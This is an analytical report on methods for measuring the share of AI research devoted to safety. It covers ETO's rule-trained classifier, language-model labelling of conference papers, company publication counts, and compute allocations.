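| Universities, whole papers | 795 | 6,104 | 6,899 | 11.5% |
| Companies, whole papers | 383 | 2,157 | 2,540 | 15.1% |
| Both, whole papers | 1,178 | 8,261 | 9,439 | 12.5% |
| Universities, split by author | 438 | 3,140 | 3,578 | 12.2% |
| Companies, split by author | 255 | 1,272 | 1,527 | 16.7% |

Splitting credit for each paper among its authors raises the safety share of company papers from 15.1 to 16.7 per cent, because company safety papers have fewer outside co-authors than other company papers. After the split, the companies keep 67 per cent of the credit for their safety papers but only 59 per cent for the rest. The increase is small here, but it could be larger for a laboratory that does its safety research in-house and its applied work with partners.

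These shares are far above ETO's 2 per cent for all AI research, but they use a different denominator and definition. Strauss and colleagues kept only papers that mention terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", and they count work on privacy, policy and bias as safety and reliability. The term "transformer" could also match papers about electrical equipment.

Counting citations instead of papers changes the result much more. In the author-split data, companies wrote 30 per cent of the papers and received 60 per cent of the citations. If safety papers in each group were cited as often as the group's other papers, weighting by citations would raise the combined safety share from 13.6 to about 14.9 per cent, only because companies would count for more.

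One argument for weighting papers by citations is that most papers change nothing and a few change the field, but the total then depends heavily on those few. The dataset lacks a citation count for OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. That is nearly three quarters of the company's recorded total, which is 17,709 after citations are split by author. Older papers have also had more time to collect citations, so a paper from 2020 has an advantage over one from 2024. ETO's Almanac avoids this problem by letting users select the most-cited tenth of each year's articles. This is a better test of whether safety research is among the field's most influential work, although citations measure attention, and they include those from capability researchers who borrow a safety technique.

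### What companies publish

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems keep most of their research on those systems private, and they may be publishing less than before. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell across companies and universities between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They also mention reports that Google DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons.

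Secrecy can raise a company's measured safety share without any new safety research. For example, a company with enough research for 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers has a safety share of 20 per cent if it publishes everything. If it withholds half the capability papers to keep them from competitors, the share rises to 33 per cent.

Companies hold back safety research too. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that a published defence can help an attacker, and that a method which makes a model both safer and more capable is worth hiding from competitors. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers at Google DeepMind told its author they find it harder to get permission to publish. Even so, capability work probably stays private more often, since it has greater commercial value and safety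 papers improve a company's reputation. Patents can reveal a little of the work that companies leave out of their papers.

Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), looked for technical work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They read through the companies' websites, then searched arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. This produced 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, which they sorted by hand:

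| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models built for study | 1 |
| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

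The mapping does not show what share of the companies' papers is about safety, because nobody counted their other papers. The largest subject in the mapping, with 39 per cent of the total, is the use of human feedback in training, which also makes models easier to sell.

Search errors can change a small total substantially. The summary on the IAPS website gives 61 papers, the number in the first version, before the team found that faulty code had excluded relevant work. Correcting the error raised the count by almost a third. The count can still miss a paper if its title lacks the search terms and the company's site doesn't link to it, and it excludes research that a company shared only as a blog post.

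*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* includes blog posts as well as papers, with 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index. The author used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve through the results for each company. The share of research about safety fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

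The fall at Anthropic surprised the author, who thinks the company's reputation for safety dates mainly from around 2023. The author also suggests that the people behind products such as Claude Code may simply have begun to post more. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. OpenAI's 59 posts span ten years, about six a year, so relabelling one post moves an average year's share by 17 percentage points. Rounding also loses information, since a post with a 45 per cent chance of being about safety counts as zero. The author advises against reading much into the gap between Google DeepMind and the others, because a blog post on a company's front page is not the same unit as a paper in an index.

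Company names can also complicate the count. ETO's corpus lists "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" as separate organisations, so anyone who wants Google's total has to add them together.

### People, money and computing power

Research can also be measured by its inputs, such as researchers' time or the hours that chips run, which can be counted whether or not the results are published. A headcount of roughly 115 organisations put the number of people working full time in September 2025 at about 600 on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The comparable estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

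That headcount covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses many academics who study safety in ordinary computer science departments. Silva's count of 1,282 safety papers at conferences in 2025 suggests that it misses a lot of people, since that is more than two papers for each of the 600 technical staff, and most papers have several authors. The numbers for individual organisations are also estimates, and are partly guesswork where only some staff work on safety. The headcount can't give safety's share of AI researchers without a matching count of everyone who does AI research.

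Staff numbers are also becoming a poorer guide to how much research gets done. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg that by August 2026 more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. A company could use agents to double its safety or capability research without changing the number of staff in either area.

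Budgets measure people and machines in the same unit, but a share of papers can't be compared directly with a share of a budget. The 16.7 per cent of company papers that are about safety therefore doesn't show that companies are halfway to the third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues called for. If a safety paper costs half as much to produce as another paper, 16.7 per cent of the papers takes only about 9 per cent of the budget, while a third of the budget would pay for half of all papers. Nobody has published the costs needed to make the conversion. The call also includes work on ethical use, which a narrow definition of safety leaves out.

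Computing power is the scarcest input to frontier AI research and has attracted the boldest promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to safety research, so the amount was fixed while the company kept growing. If its total computing power doubled every year, the pledged amount would fall to 5 per cent of the total after two years, even with the pledge kept in full.

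OpenAI did not keep its pledge of computing power for safety research, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, who co-led the team that was to receive it, wrote when he resigned that the team had at times struggled to get enough. Five people familiar with the team supported his account and said that access worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. A pledge is evidence of intention, so a data series shouldn't count it as resources used.

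Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, gives figures on how much research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Press accounts of the computing power figures disagree. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that safety used about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and that AI-driven research used 12 per cent. Ghaffary reports that 6 to 12 per cent went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. The 6 per cent figure is safer to cite because it appears in both accounts, but it covers only one week and is the company's own estimate. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements.

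Monitoring is a safeguard on a system in use, so it belongs in a measure of safety spending but not of safety research. This applies to OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that monitoring its most capable models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power spent on running the monitored work. The estimate is unrelated to the 20 per cent pledged in 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its computing power it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, monitoring would take 2 per cent of the total.

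Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor to check them. In their made-up example, research without significant capability benefits uses 4 per cent of the company's computing power, and capability research uses 64 per cent. That 4 per cent of all computing power is 6 per cent of the computing power used for research, so anyone reporting a share needs to state the denominator. Adding the 4 per cent used by programs that monitor for misuse brings the safety total to 8 per cent of all computing power.

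Gan points out that a company can find extra computing power for safety by serving customers less or by doing less capability research. Either change raises safety's share of research, but only the second slows capability research, so a useful disclosure would separately list the computing power used to serve customers.

Dean and Larsen also count any work with a capability benefit as capability research, even if it improves safety too, whereas most paper counts treat such mixed work as safety research. Under their rule, training on human feedback, the largest group of papers in the IAPS mapping, would mostly count as capability research. The same laboratory could then honestly report a high safety share of papers and a low safety share of computing power. The rule suits a regulator who fears that companies will pass off capability research as safety. Dean and Larsen think that, with further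 measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even when companies try to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all computing power, auditors could verify a large cut in capability research, but could not tell whether safety research had doubled from 4 per cent to 8.

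## Training a classifier from rules: the Georgetown measurement

ETO has to label well over a million AI articles, far too many for its staff to read. They therefore read a small sample, wrote rules that roughly reproduce their judgements, and trained a classifier on the labels those rules produced. The often-quoted figure of 2 per cent comes from that classifier.

### From clusters to single papers

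Georgetown's earlier attempt, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), labelled clusters of papers. The clusters came from a map that groups papers by who cites whom, which belongs to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the policy research centre that runs ETO. Toner and Acharya collected phrases typical of robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what its goal should be). They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of papers contained one of the phrases and at least half were about AI. They cut the list to 13 by reading titles, then to eight by reading a sample of abstracts. Those eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

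Citations can lead to safety papers that contain none of the phrases. But the method counts every paper in the chosen clusters, even though roughly one in five looked irrelevant in some of them, and it misses any safety paper outside them. The clusters also don't last, since a major update of the map in August 2021 replaced all eight before the study came out.

The classifier that ETO launched in 2023 still uses keywords and groups of similar papers, but as evidence about one article at a time.

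### Reading 2,806 abstracts

According to the documentation of ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus*, the staff first gathered articles that might concern safety, some from the AI articles in the corpus and others from recent safety-related conferences, workshops and repositories. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each article as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of these articles and agreed with the staff on 75 per cent.

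ETO then added 15,000 AI articles that nobody had read, bringing the total to 17,806, and divided all of them into three sets. The development set (15 per cent) was for writing rules, the training set (70 per cent) for training the classifier, and the validation set (15 per cent) for testing it.

### Eighty-three rules

Weak supervision means training a classifier on labels from many imperfect rules. Each rule checks an article for one sign and labels it "safety" or "not safety" only if the sign is present. ETO used 83 rules. Sixty-nine matched keywords, text patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year of publication. The other 14 depended on which group of similarly worded articles an article was in.

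The software, Snorkel Flow, proposed some of the rules, and ETO kept those with at least 74 per cent precision on the development set. In that set, 99 per cent of articles received a vote from at least one rule, and the average article received 5.3 votes. The votes conflicted on 10.5 per cent of articles.

The paper in this example, "Robust Pedestrian Detection in Fog" (2021), is invented, as are the rules in the table, which follow the style that ETO describes. The abstract first says that self-driving cars can fail when fog corrupts the camera image. It then proposes a new way to combine camera and radar data and reports state-of-the-art accuracy on two benchmarks.

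| Rule | Vote | Precision | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robust" appears with "noise" or "corrupt" | Safety | 75% | 7.0 |
| "Fail" appears near "car" or "vehicle" | Safety | 75% | 7.0 |
| "State-of-the-art" appears with "benchmark" | Not safety | 85% | 0.41 |
| Published at a computer-vision conference | Not safety | 80% | 0.58 |
| Wording resembles papers on object detection | Not safety | 90% | 0.26 |
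| "Explain" or "interpret" appears in the title | None | – | – |
| Published before 2016 | None | 80% | – |

A simple majority would label the paper "not safety", by three votes to two. ETO doesn't describe how it combined the votes, but a common method weights each one by how much it should change the odds, meaning the probability that the paper is about safety divided by the probability that it isn't. Suppose 30 per cent of the articles in the set are about safety, so the odds start at 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Among articles that the first rule labels as safety, the odds are 0.75 / 0.25, or 3, which is 7 times the starting odds. If the rules err independently, their factors multiply:

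0.43 × 7.0 × 7.0 × 0.41 × 0.58 × 0.26 ≈ 1.3

Odds of 1.3 correspond to a probability of 57 per cent, so the weak label is "safety". But the rules don't err independently. The conference rule and the wording rule both mostly detect that this is a vision paper, and counting that fact twice makes this probability too low. A human reader applying ETO's definition would also find the paper hard to label, because it is about robustness but stresses benchmark gains.

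A precision of 74 per cent makes a "not safety" vote much weaker evidence than a "safety" vote. When 70 per cent of articles aren't about safety, a "not safety" rule that is right 74 per cent of the time does little better than chance, and its vote multiplies the odds that an article is about safety by 0.82. If ETO applied the same threshold to both kinds of rule, some of its "not safety" rules may have contributed very little.

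The date rule is a bigger concern for anyone measuring a trend. If the same paper had appeared in 2015, that rule would have labelled it "not safety", lowering the probability to 43 per cent and changing the final label. ETO says it used publication year as a cue. Such a rule improves accuracy on average if safety papers really were rarer in earlier years, but it also builds part of the expected growth into the labels. A classifier used to measure growth should leave dates out.

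### From weak labels to a classifier

ETO then trained a logistic regression on the weak labels. The model gives each feature of an article a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. It can use signs that no rule mentions. For example, if articles that the rules label as safety often contain "worst-case guarantee", that phrase may get a positive weight. But the model cannot identify a type of safety research that all the rules miss.

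That limitation probably matters more each year. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) warn in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that keyword searches risk becoming outdated, and most of the safety rules are a kind of keyword search. ETO wrote the rules by 2023, and research on language models has added many new terms since then. The corpus's change log lists no retraining of the safety classifier in that time.

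Weak supervision is attractive because it is fast. *How Georgetown University's CSET uses Snorkel Flow to build NLP applications* (2022), a customer story by Snorkel AI, which sells the software, reports that CSET labelled 107,000 items with just over 60 rules and reached 85 per cent precision within days. Those figures appear to come from a different classifier, so they are little help in judging the accuracy of the safety labels.

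### The test results

On the validation set, the safety classifier had a precision of 73.1 per cent and a recall of 79.8 per cent. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which penalises a low value of either, was 76.3 per cent. ETO also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5 per cent. This is the plain average of the F1 for safety articles and the F1 for all other articles, so the F1 for the other articles must be 88.7 per cent.

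ETO doesn't state what share of the test articles were about safety, but only a share of about 31 per cent fits all of these scores. Safety articles are far rarer in the corpus as a whole, so precision there may well be lower than 73 per cent.

The test was also small. If the 2,806 annotated articles were divided among the three sets in proportion to the sets' sizes, about 420 were in the validation set, of which about 130 were about safety. The classifier would have found about 104 of these, missed 26 and wrongly labelled 38 others as safety. With so few articles, chance could move the precision or the recall by about 7 percentage points either way. The documentation mentions no separate set for a final test, and if ETO also used the validation set to choose the model's settings, the scores are somewhat too high.

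By the same reconstruction, the classifier's labels match the staff's on about 85 per cent of articles, which is odd because the other CSET researchers matched them on only 75 per cent. Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.65 for the classifier and 0.42 for the researchers, if the researchers applied the safety label about as often as the staff did. The 256 articles may have been unusually hard. Otherwise, the classifier has learned the staff's own habits of judgement, including some that the other researchers don't share.

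For comparison, Aiken and colleagues report an F1 of 77 per cent for CSET's cybersecurity classifier and 93 per cent for its classifier for research on developing large language models. CSET built the second by giving instructions to a language model, a method it has not adopted for safety research.

### Three releases

ETO publishes the counts in its Research Almanac, each time for a six-year period. It calculates growth by comparing the last year of the period with the first.

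| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2024 | April 2025 | 2026 |
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (inferred) |
| Growth | 315% | 312% | – |
| Share of AI research | 2% | about 2% | about 3% (inferred) |
| With American authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| With Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which introduced the 2019–2024 data, gives no new overall share for safety, but the country tables imply about 3 per cent. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. For all AI research, it lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25 per cent, which implies about 1.84 million worldwide. Rounding in the published percentages could put the safety share anywhere from 2.9 to 3.2 per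 cent. The estimate assumes that articles with no recorded affiliation are about equally common in both tables.

Dividing one table by the other also gives a safety share for each country:

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | All AI articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 261,681 | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 459,932 | 119% | 1.5% |
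| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 66,723 | 43% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 77,219 | 48% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 186,797 | 212% | 1.2% |

India's growth looks large because it started from so few articles. If growth was steady, its total implies about 65 safety articles in 2019 and about 1,000 in 2024. ETO's usual warning about missing Chinese-language journals applies to China's figures.

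Companies have higher shares than countries, at 9 per cent for IBM, 7 per cent for Microsoft and Meta, and 4 per cent for Baidu. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, although the tenth company has only 76. Scholarly databases often miss work by OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why the releases don't form one series

The drop in American safety articles between releases in the first table probably reflects a change in how ETO counted them, rather than a decline in American research. The 2018–2023 release implies about 13,500 safety articles with American authors (30 per cent of 45,000), and the next release has 11,829. The two periods share five years, so if ETO had counted those years the same way in both releases, the United States must have published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. Yet the current table shows American output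 growing by 66 per cent from 2019 to 2024. For both to be true, American output would have had to fall by nearly two thirds between 2018 and 2019, during a boom.

The likelier explanation is that ETO's data changed. In December 2024, Aiken and colleagues listed six sources for the corpus, including Clarivate's Web of Science, a large commercial database. The current documentation lists five and omits Web of Science. The change log for 16 October 2025 records updated sources and a new method for identifying authors' organisations. The sources had also changed in November 2023. Such changes can alter the count for a given year, such as 2020, from one release to the next.

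It isn't clear which change reduced the American share of safety articles from 40 to 21 per cent. The American share of all AI articles fell too, but only from 18 to 14 per cent, so an adjustment that affected every subject equally can't be the whole reason. Some of the fall may be real, since the output of the other leading countries is growing faster.

Another problem is that the headline figure of 2 per cent pools six years, which hides a near doubling in safety's share of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI research* (2024) counts about 1.2 million AI articles in 2017–2022 and reports growth of 121 per cent, against 315 per cent for safety. Safety's share in 2022 was therefore about 1.9 times its share in 2017 (4.15 / 2.21). If both counts grew at steady rates, the share rose from about 1.7 to 3.2 per cent.

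The headline figure of 2 per cent was also low, since 30,000 articles out of 1.2 million is 2.5 per cent. The like-for-like increase is therefore from 2.5 per cent to the inferred 3 per cent, and the change of sources might account for all of it. Starting from the published 2 per cent would make the share appear to have grown by half.

### Repeating the count

Nobody outside Georgetown can download the Merged Academic Corpus, because parts of it are under commercial licence. But anyone can download the labels for works listed in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works and one of the corpus's five sources. ETO's *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex* uses the same classifiers as the corpus and records the result in a field called `is_ai_safety`. A reader can repeat the count as follows:

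1. Download the overlay from the data archive Zenodo and write down the version. CSET (2026) released version 5.17.0 on 25 May 2026, as a 2.8-gigabyte zip file.
2. Keep the works for which `is_ai` is true. These are the denominator.
3. Among them, count the works for which `is_ai_safety` is true.
4. Match each work's ID with OpenAlex to find its year, its type and its authors' countries, none of which the overlay contains.
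5. Remove datasets, software and anything else that isn't a paper.
6. Work out the share for each year separately, and treat the latest two years as incomplete.

A missing safety field in the file means that the safety classifier was never run on the work, not that the work was labelled "false". This happens when a work has no English title or abstract or wasn't classed as AI.

Step 5 has become more important since OpenAlex rebuilt its catalogue. According to OpenAlex (2025), the rebuild added 190 million works, including datasets and software. *Rewrite data becomes default TUESDAY (Nov 4)* (Priem, 2025) dates the switch to 4 November 2025. The overlay that CSET (2025) released in October 2025 was 2.0 gigabytes, and the file has since grown by 40 per cent. Counts from the two versions are not comparable, and neither are counts from two releases of the Almanac.

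The totals won't match the Almanac's exactly. Some articles in the corpus aren't in OpenAlex, and OpenAlex may list a preprint and its journal version separately where ETO has merged them. The two sources may also date an article differently. These differences should affect shares less than counts.

The overlay still has a large advantage over the published figures. A single version covers every year since 2010 with the same sources and classifier, so its yearly series avoids the breaks between releases, although any effect of the date rules remains. It also identifies the individual works, so a sceptical reader can read the abstracts of a random sample of 200 works labelled safety.

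## Labelling papers with a language model

A language model can use the codebook as its instructions and label each paper from its title and abstract, so it needs no hand-written rules like ETO's. CSET already uses this method for two other subjects, chip design and the development of large language models. Aiken and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise each paper in a sentence and then, with a separate prompt, classify the summary. They gave the model instructions but no labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot labelling. They labelled a small set of papers by hand to draft the prompts and a larger random sample to test them, but far fewer than they would have needed to train a classifier.

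For papers on developing language models, precision was 88 per cent and recall 100 per cent. For chip papers, precision was 86 per cent and recall 73 per cent, which gives an F1 of 79 per cent. ETO's *New features* describes the results as on par with its earlier methods, and for chips that is about right, since the rule-trained safety classifier scored 76 per cent. The perfect recall for language-model papers may only mean that the test sample contained few of them. If it contained 20, a method with a true recall of 86 per cent would find them all one time in twenty. Labelling safety papers is probably closer in difficulty to labelling chip papers, because both subjects overlap with neighbouring ones.

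### From codebook to label

The prompt contains almost the whole codebook, with a definition of each category, rules for borderline papers, an instruction for doubtful ones and a fixed format for the answer. Roytburg and Miller's prompt fits on a page. The longer of Silva's two prompts has about 4,100 words and covers difficult cases such as attacks on language models. Small rules can change the count. For example, Roytburg and Miller told their model to exclude papers about a dataset or survey without a novel contribution to safety or ethics, which may have removed some safety benchmarks.

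It also helps to have the model quote the relevant text before it assigns a label. Silva's prompt requires the model to copy the phrase that shows how an abstract treats race before coding that field. The same rule would suit safety labels, since a reader could then check most of them by reading one sentence.

Most AI papers have nothing to do with safety, so Silva first screens them with a short prompt. It tells the model to keep a paper when unsure, because the second pass can remove papers kept by mistake but can't restore those dropped by mistake. The first pass kept 8,374 of 69,290 papers, classing 3,172 as safety and 5,202 as ethics. Using the long prompt only on these papers cut the cost by about 81 per cent, which implies that screening a paper costs about 7 per cent as much as coding it in detail.

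The second, stricter pass scores how central safety or ethics is to each paper and removes those where it is a minor topic, which left Silva with 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. This pass can't move papers between classes, so if the model classifies a "safety" paper as mainly about ethics, the pass records the mismatch but leaves the paper in the safety class.

A model from another family then relabels a sample of the papers using the same prompts, and people read the ones on which the two models disagree. They should also read some on which the models agree.

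### Keywords before the model

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, including workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials. They first filtered these by keyword, which takes little compute, leaving 11,831. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified the remaining papers, eight at a time, and kept 6,442.

In their test, the safety list matched 91 per cent of 75 known safety papers. That figure probably overstates the list's coverage, because the test papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. A safety paper that used only newer terms would not have matched the list, and so would not have reached the model.

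The keyword filter also passed 13 per cent of papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, but only 6 per cent at ICLR, which publishes similar work. The model then removed 47 per cent of the NeurIPS papers that had passed and just 2 per cent of the ICLR ones, which left 6.7 per cent of all NeurIPS papers and 5.7 per cent of all ICLR papers. The model seems to have corrected a filter that was too loose at NeurIPS. If the filter was too tight at ICLR, the model couldn't correct that, because it was given only the papers that passed.

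Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, but this appears to be raw agreement, because 0.925 is exactly 111 divided by 120 and 111 is the number of papers they give alongside it. If the annotators accepted about 60 per cent of the papers, roughly the model's average rate at the conferences sampled, kappa would be about 0.84, which is still high. One annotator agreed with the model on 109 papers and the other on 113.

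Roytburg and Miller wanted to study co-authorship, so they don't report the share of papers about safety. Their final keyword scores put 2,874 papers in safety alone and 609 in both safety and ethics. This implies a safety share of 2.8 per cent for the whole period, or 3.4 per cent if the papers in both categories are included. Their data lack the 2025 papers from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

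### Two series that nearly coincide

The AI Safety Research Tracker uses a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, without the keywords. The model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026 and labelled 2,328 of them (4.2 per cent) as safety papers. Silva covers those three conferences and seven others from 2020 to 2025.

| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Share | Silva: safety papers | Share |
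|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 | 0.7% | 34 of 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 of 4,674 | 0.7% | 126 of 16,935 for 2021 and 2022 together (inferred) | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 of 4,998 | 1.0% | | |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% | 160 of 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% | 580 of 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% | 1,282 of 20,160 | 6.4% |
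| 2026 | 999 of 11,979 (no NeurIPS yet) | 8.3% | – | – |

The match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the two projects could share the same errors. The three shared conferences supply 59 per cent of Silva's papers, the two projects define their classes in nearly the same way, and Silva used a later version of the same DeepSeek model. The match does show that the result doesn't depend on one team's code, and both series rise most sharply between 2023 and 2024.

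The early counts of safety papers are too small to support precise claims about growth. The Tracker reports a roughly 25-fold rise in the share since 2019, but 2019 has only nine safety papers. Three more that year would cut the rise to about 19-fold.

The two projects agree less well on what safety researchers study. Silva assigns 28 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, to four topics closely tied to catastrophic risk: controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. The Tracker assigns 101 safety papers, or 4.3 per cent, to the same topics. The Tracker's extra year of data may explain part of the gap, since some of these topics are new.

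Shares within safety research can also mislead. Silva describes agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason, as having almost disappeared, because its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 per cent in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers went from six to about eight over the same period.

The Tracker also searched the full text of its safety papers for funders and organisations by keyword, then used a language model to confirm each match. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had one, or 16 per cent. Most of the growth in safety papers therefore came from researchers outside the listed organisations and funders. The Tracker estimates that it missed around a tenth of organisational affiliations, far too few to change that conclusion.

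The Tracker's makers report no agreement figures. Silva does.

### Checking the labels against a second model

Silva had Gemma 4, a model from a different family, relabel 400 papers from the first pass and 454 from the second. The samples deliberately overrepresent the rarer kinds of paper, so most of the agreement figures below are weighted to match the whole corpus. One author then judged every disagreement on the labels used in the findings.

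| Label | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Disputes in which the author backed the study's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop at screening | 98% | 0.89 | 0.97 | 12 of 30 |
| Which of the four classes | 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | – |
| Safety or ethics central enough | 85% | 0.46 | 0.79 | 29 of 34 |
| Topic group within the class | 85% | 0.83 | 0.84 | – |
| Mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 25 of 32 |
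| Focuses on race | 98% | 0.75 | 0.98 | 11 of 12 |
| Names Black communities | 100% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 8 of 12 |
| Vocabulary used for racial harm | 96% | 0.46 | 0.95 | 11 of 11 |

Three of these labels have the same raw agreement, 85 per cent, but very different kappas, because the agreement expected by chance differs. On these figures, two labellers would pick the same topic group by chance only about 12 per cent of the time, because there are many groups to choose from. Chance agreement is about 50 per cent for mentions of harm, and about 72 per cent for centrality because both models pass most papers.

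The centrality figures can be worked out further. The study's own model passed 77 per cent of the screened papers. To produce both 85 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.46, Gemma must have passed about 91 per cent:

chance agreement = 0.77 × 0.91 + 0.23 × 0.09 ≈ 0.72

kappa = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

On these numbers, Gemma would have kept nearly two thirds of the papers that the study's model rejected. With Gemma, Silva would have ended up with about 7,600 safety and ethics papers instead of 6,408.

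Gwet's AC1 also corrects for chance agreement, but assumes much less of it when one label dominates. Silva cites an AC1 of 0.79 to show that the low kappa partly reflects the lopsided split between labels. That is a fair point, but kappa is more informative here because the second pass is meant to find papers to remove, and the two models largely disagree about which ones those are. Kappa's 95 per cent confidence interval is also wide, from 0.30 to 0.61.

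### One human judge

Across all labels, the author agreed with the study in 96 of 131 disputes (73 per cent). About half of the disputes concern race or harm to people. In the 64 that affect the size of the safety and ethics classes, the author agreed with the study 41 times. The author agreed in 29 of the 34 disputes about centrality, which is good evidence that the stricter model applied the definition as intended. Agreement was lower for screening, but all 18 errors were papers that the study kept and the author would have dropped, and the screen is meant to err towards keeping papers.

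These figures don't measure accuracy over the whole corpus, because the author read only disputed papers. There was only one annotator, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed. Silva promises to state whether the author could see the models' labels while judging, but the description of the procedure omits this.

The check for missed papers is also weak. The sample included 200 of the 60,916 papers in the two classes that the screen discards. If 1 per cent of the discarded papers were about safety or ethics, the study would be missing about 600 papers, and a random sample of 200 would have about a one in seven chance of containing none of them.

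The uncertainty about centrality matters most for the growth rate. Silva argues that the rise in safety research is not an artefact of the lenient screen, because the confirmed share is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the screened share in every year. (The totals imply slightly less, 1.4 points on average.) A constant gap does show that the rise is real in percentage points, but it also makes the two shares grow by different multiples. The screened share rose about fourfold, from about 2 to about 8 per cent, while the confirmed share rose 13-fold. Choosing between those multiples depends on the centrality label, which has the lowest agreement of any label that affects the safety count.

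In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three doctoral students apply the same codebooks to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on texts that also divided the students. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among people, and between people and capable models. These results give a reason to doubt Silva's assumption that when two models disagree, one of them is wrong. The disagreement may call for a clearer rule rather than a judge to choose between the two labels for each paper.

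### When the wording of the prompt changes the labels

Two prompts that mean the same thing can produce different labels. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 versions of an instruction for sorting 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for. Depending on the version, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6 to 80.8 per cent, and a small Llama model's from 39.2 to 75.6 per cent. The wording mattered much less on a second task, rating the truth of political claims.

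Both models were small and old by 2026, and Liu's example prompts list the categories without defining them. A recent model with a full codebook would probably label papers more consistently. But none of the three conference studies reports how much its count changes when someone rewords the prompt.

In an experiment in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), replacing words in the prompt with synonyms moved the results by only about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance, while restructuring the clauses moved them by 8 to 28 points compared with the other versions. A test that only swaps synonyms would therefore miss most of the variation that rewording can cause. It would be better to restructure the prompt several ways, run each version on the same few hundred papers, and publish the resulting range of safety shares.

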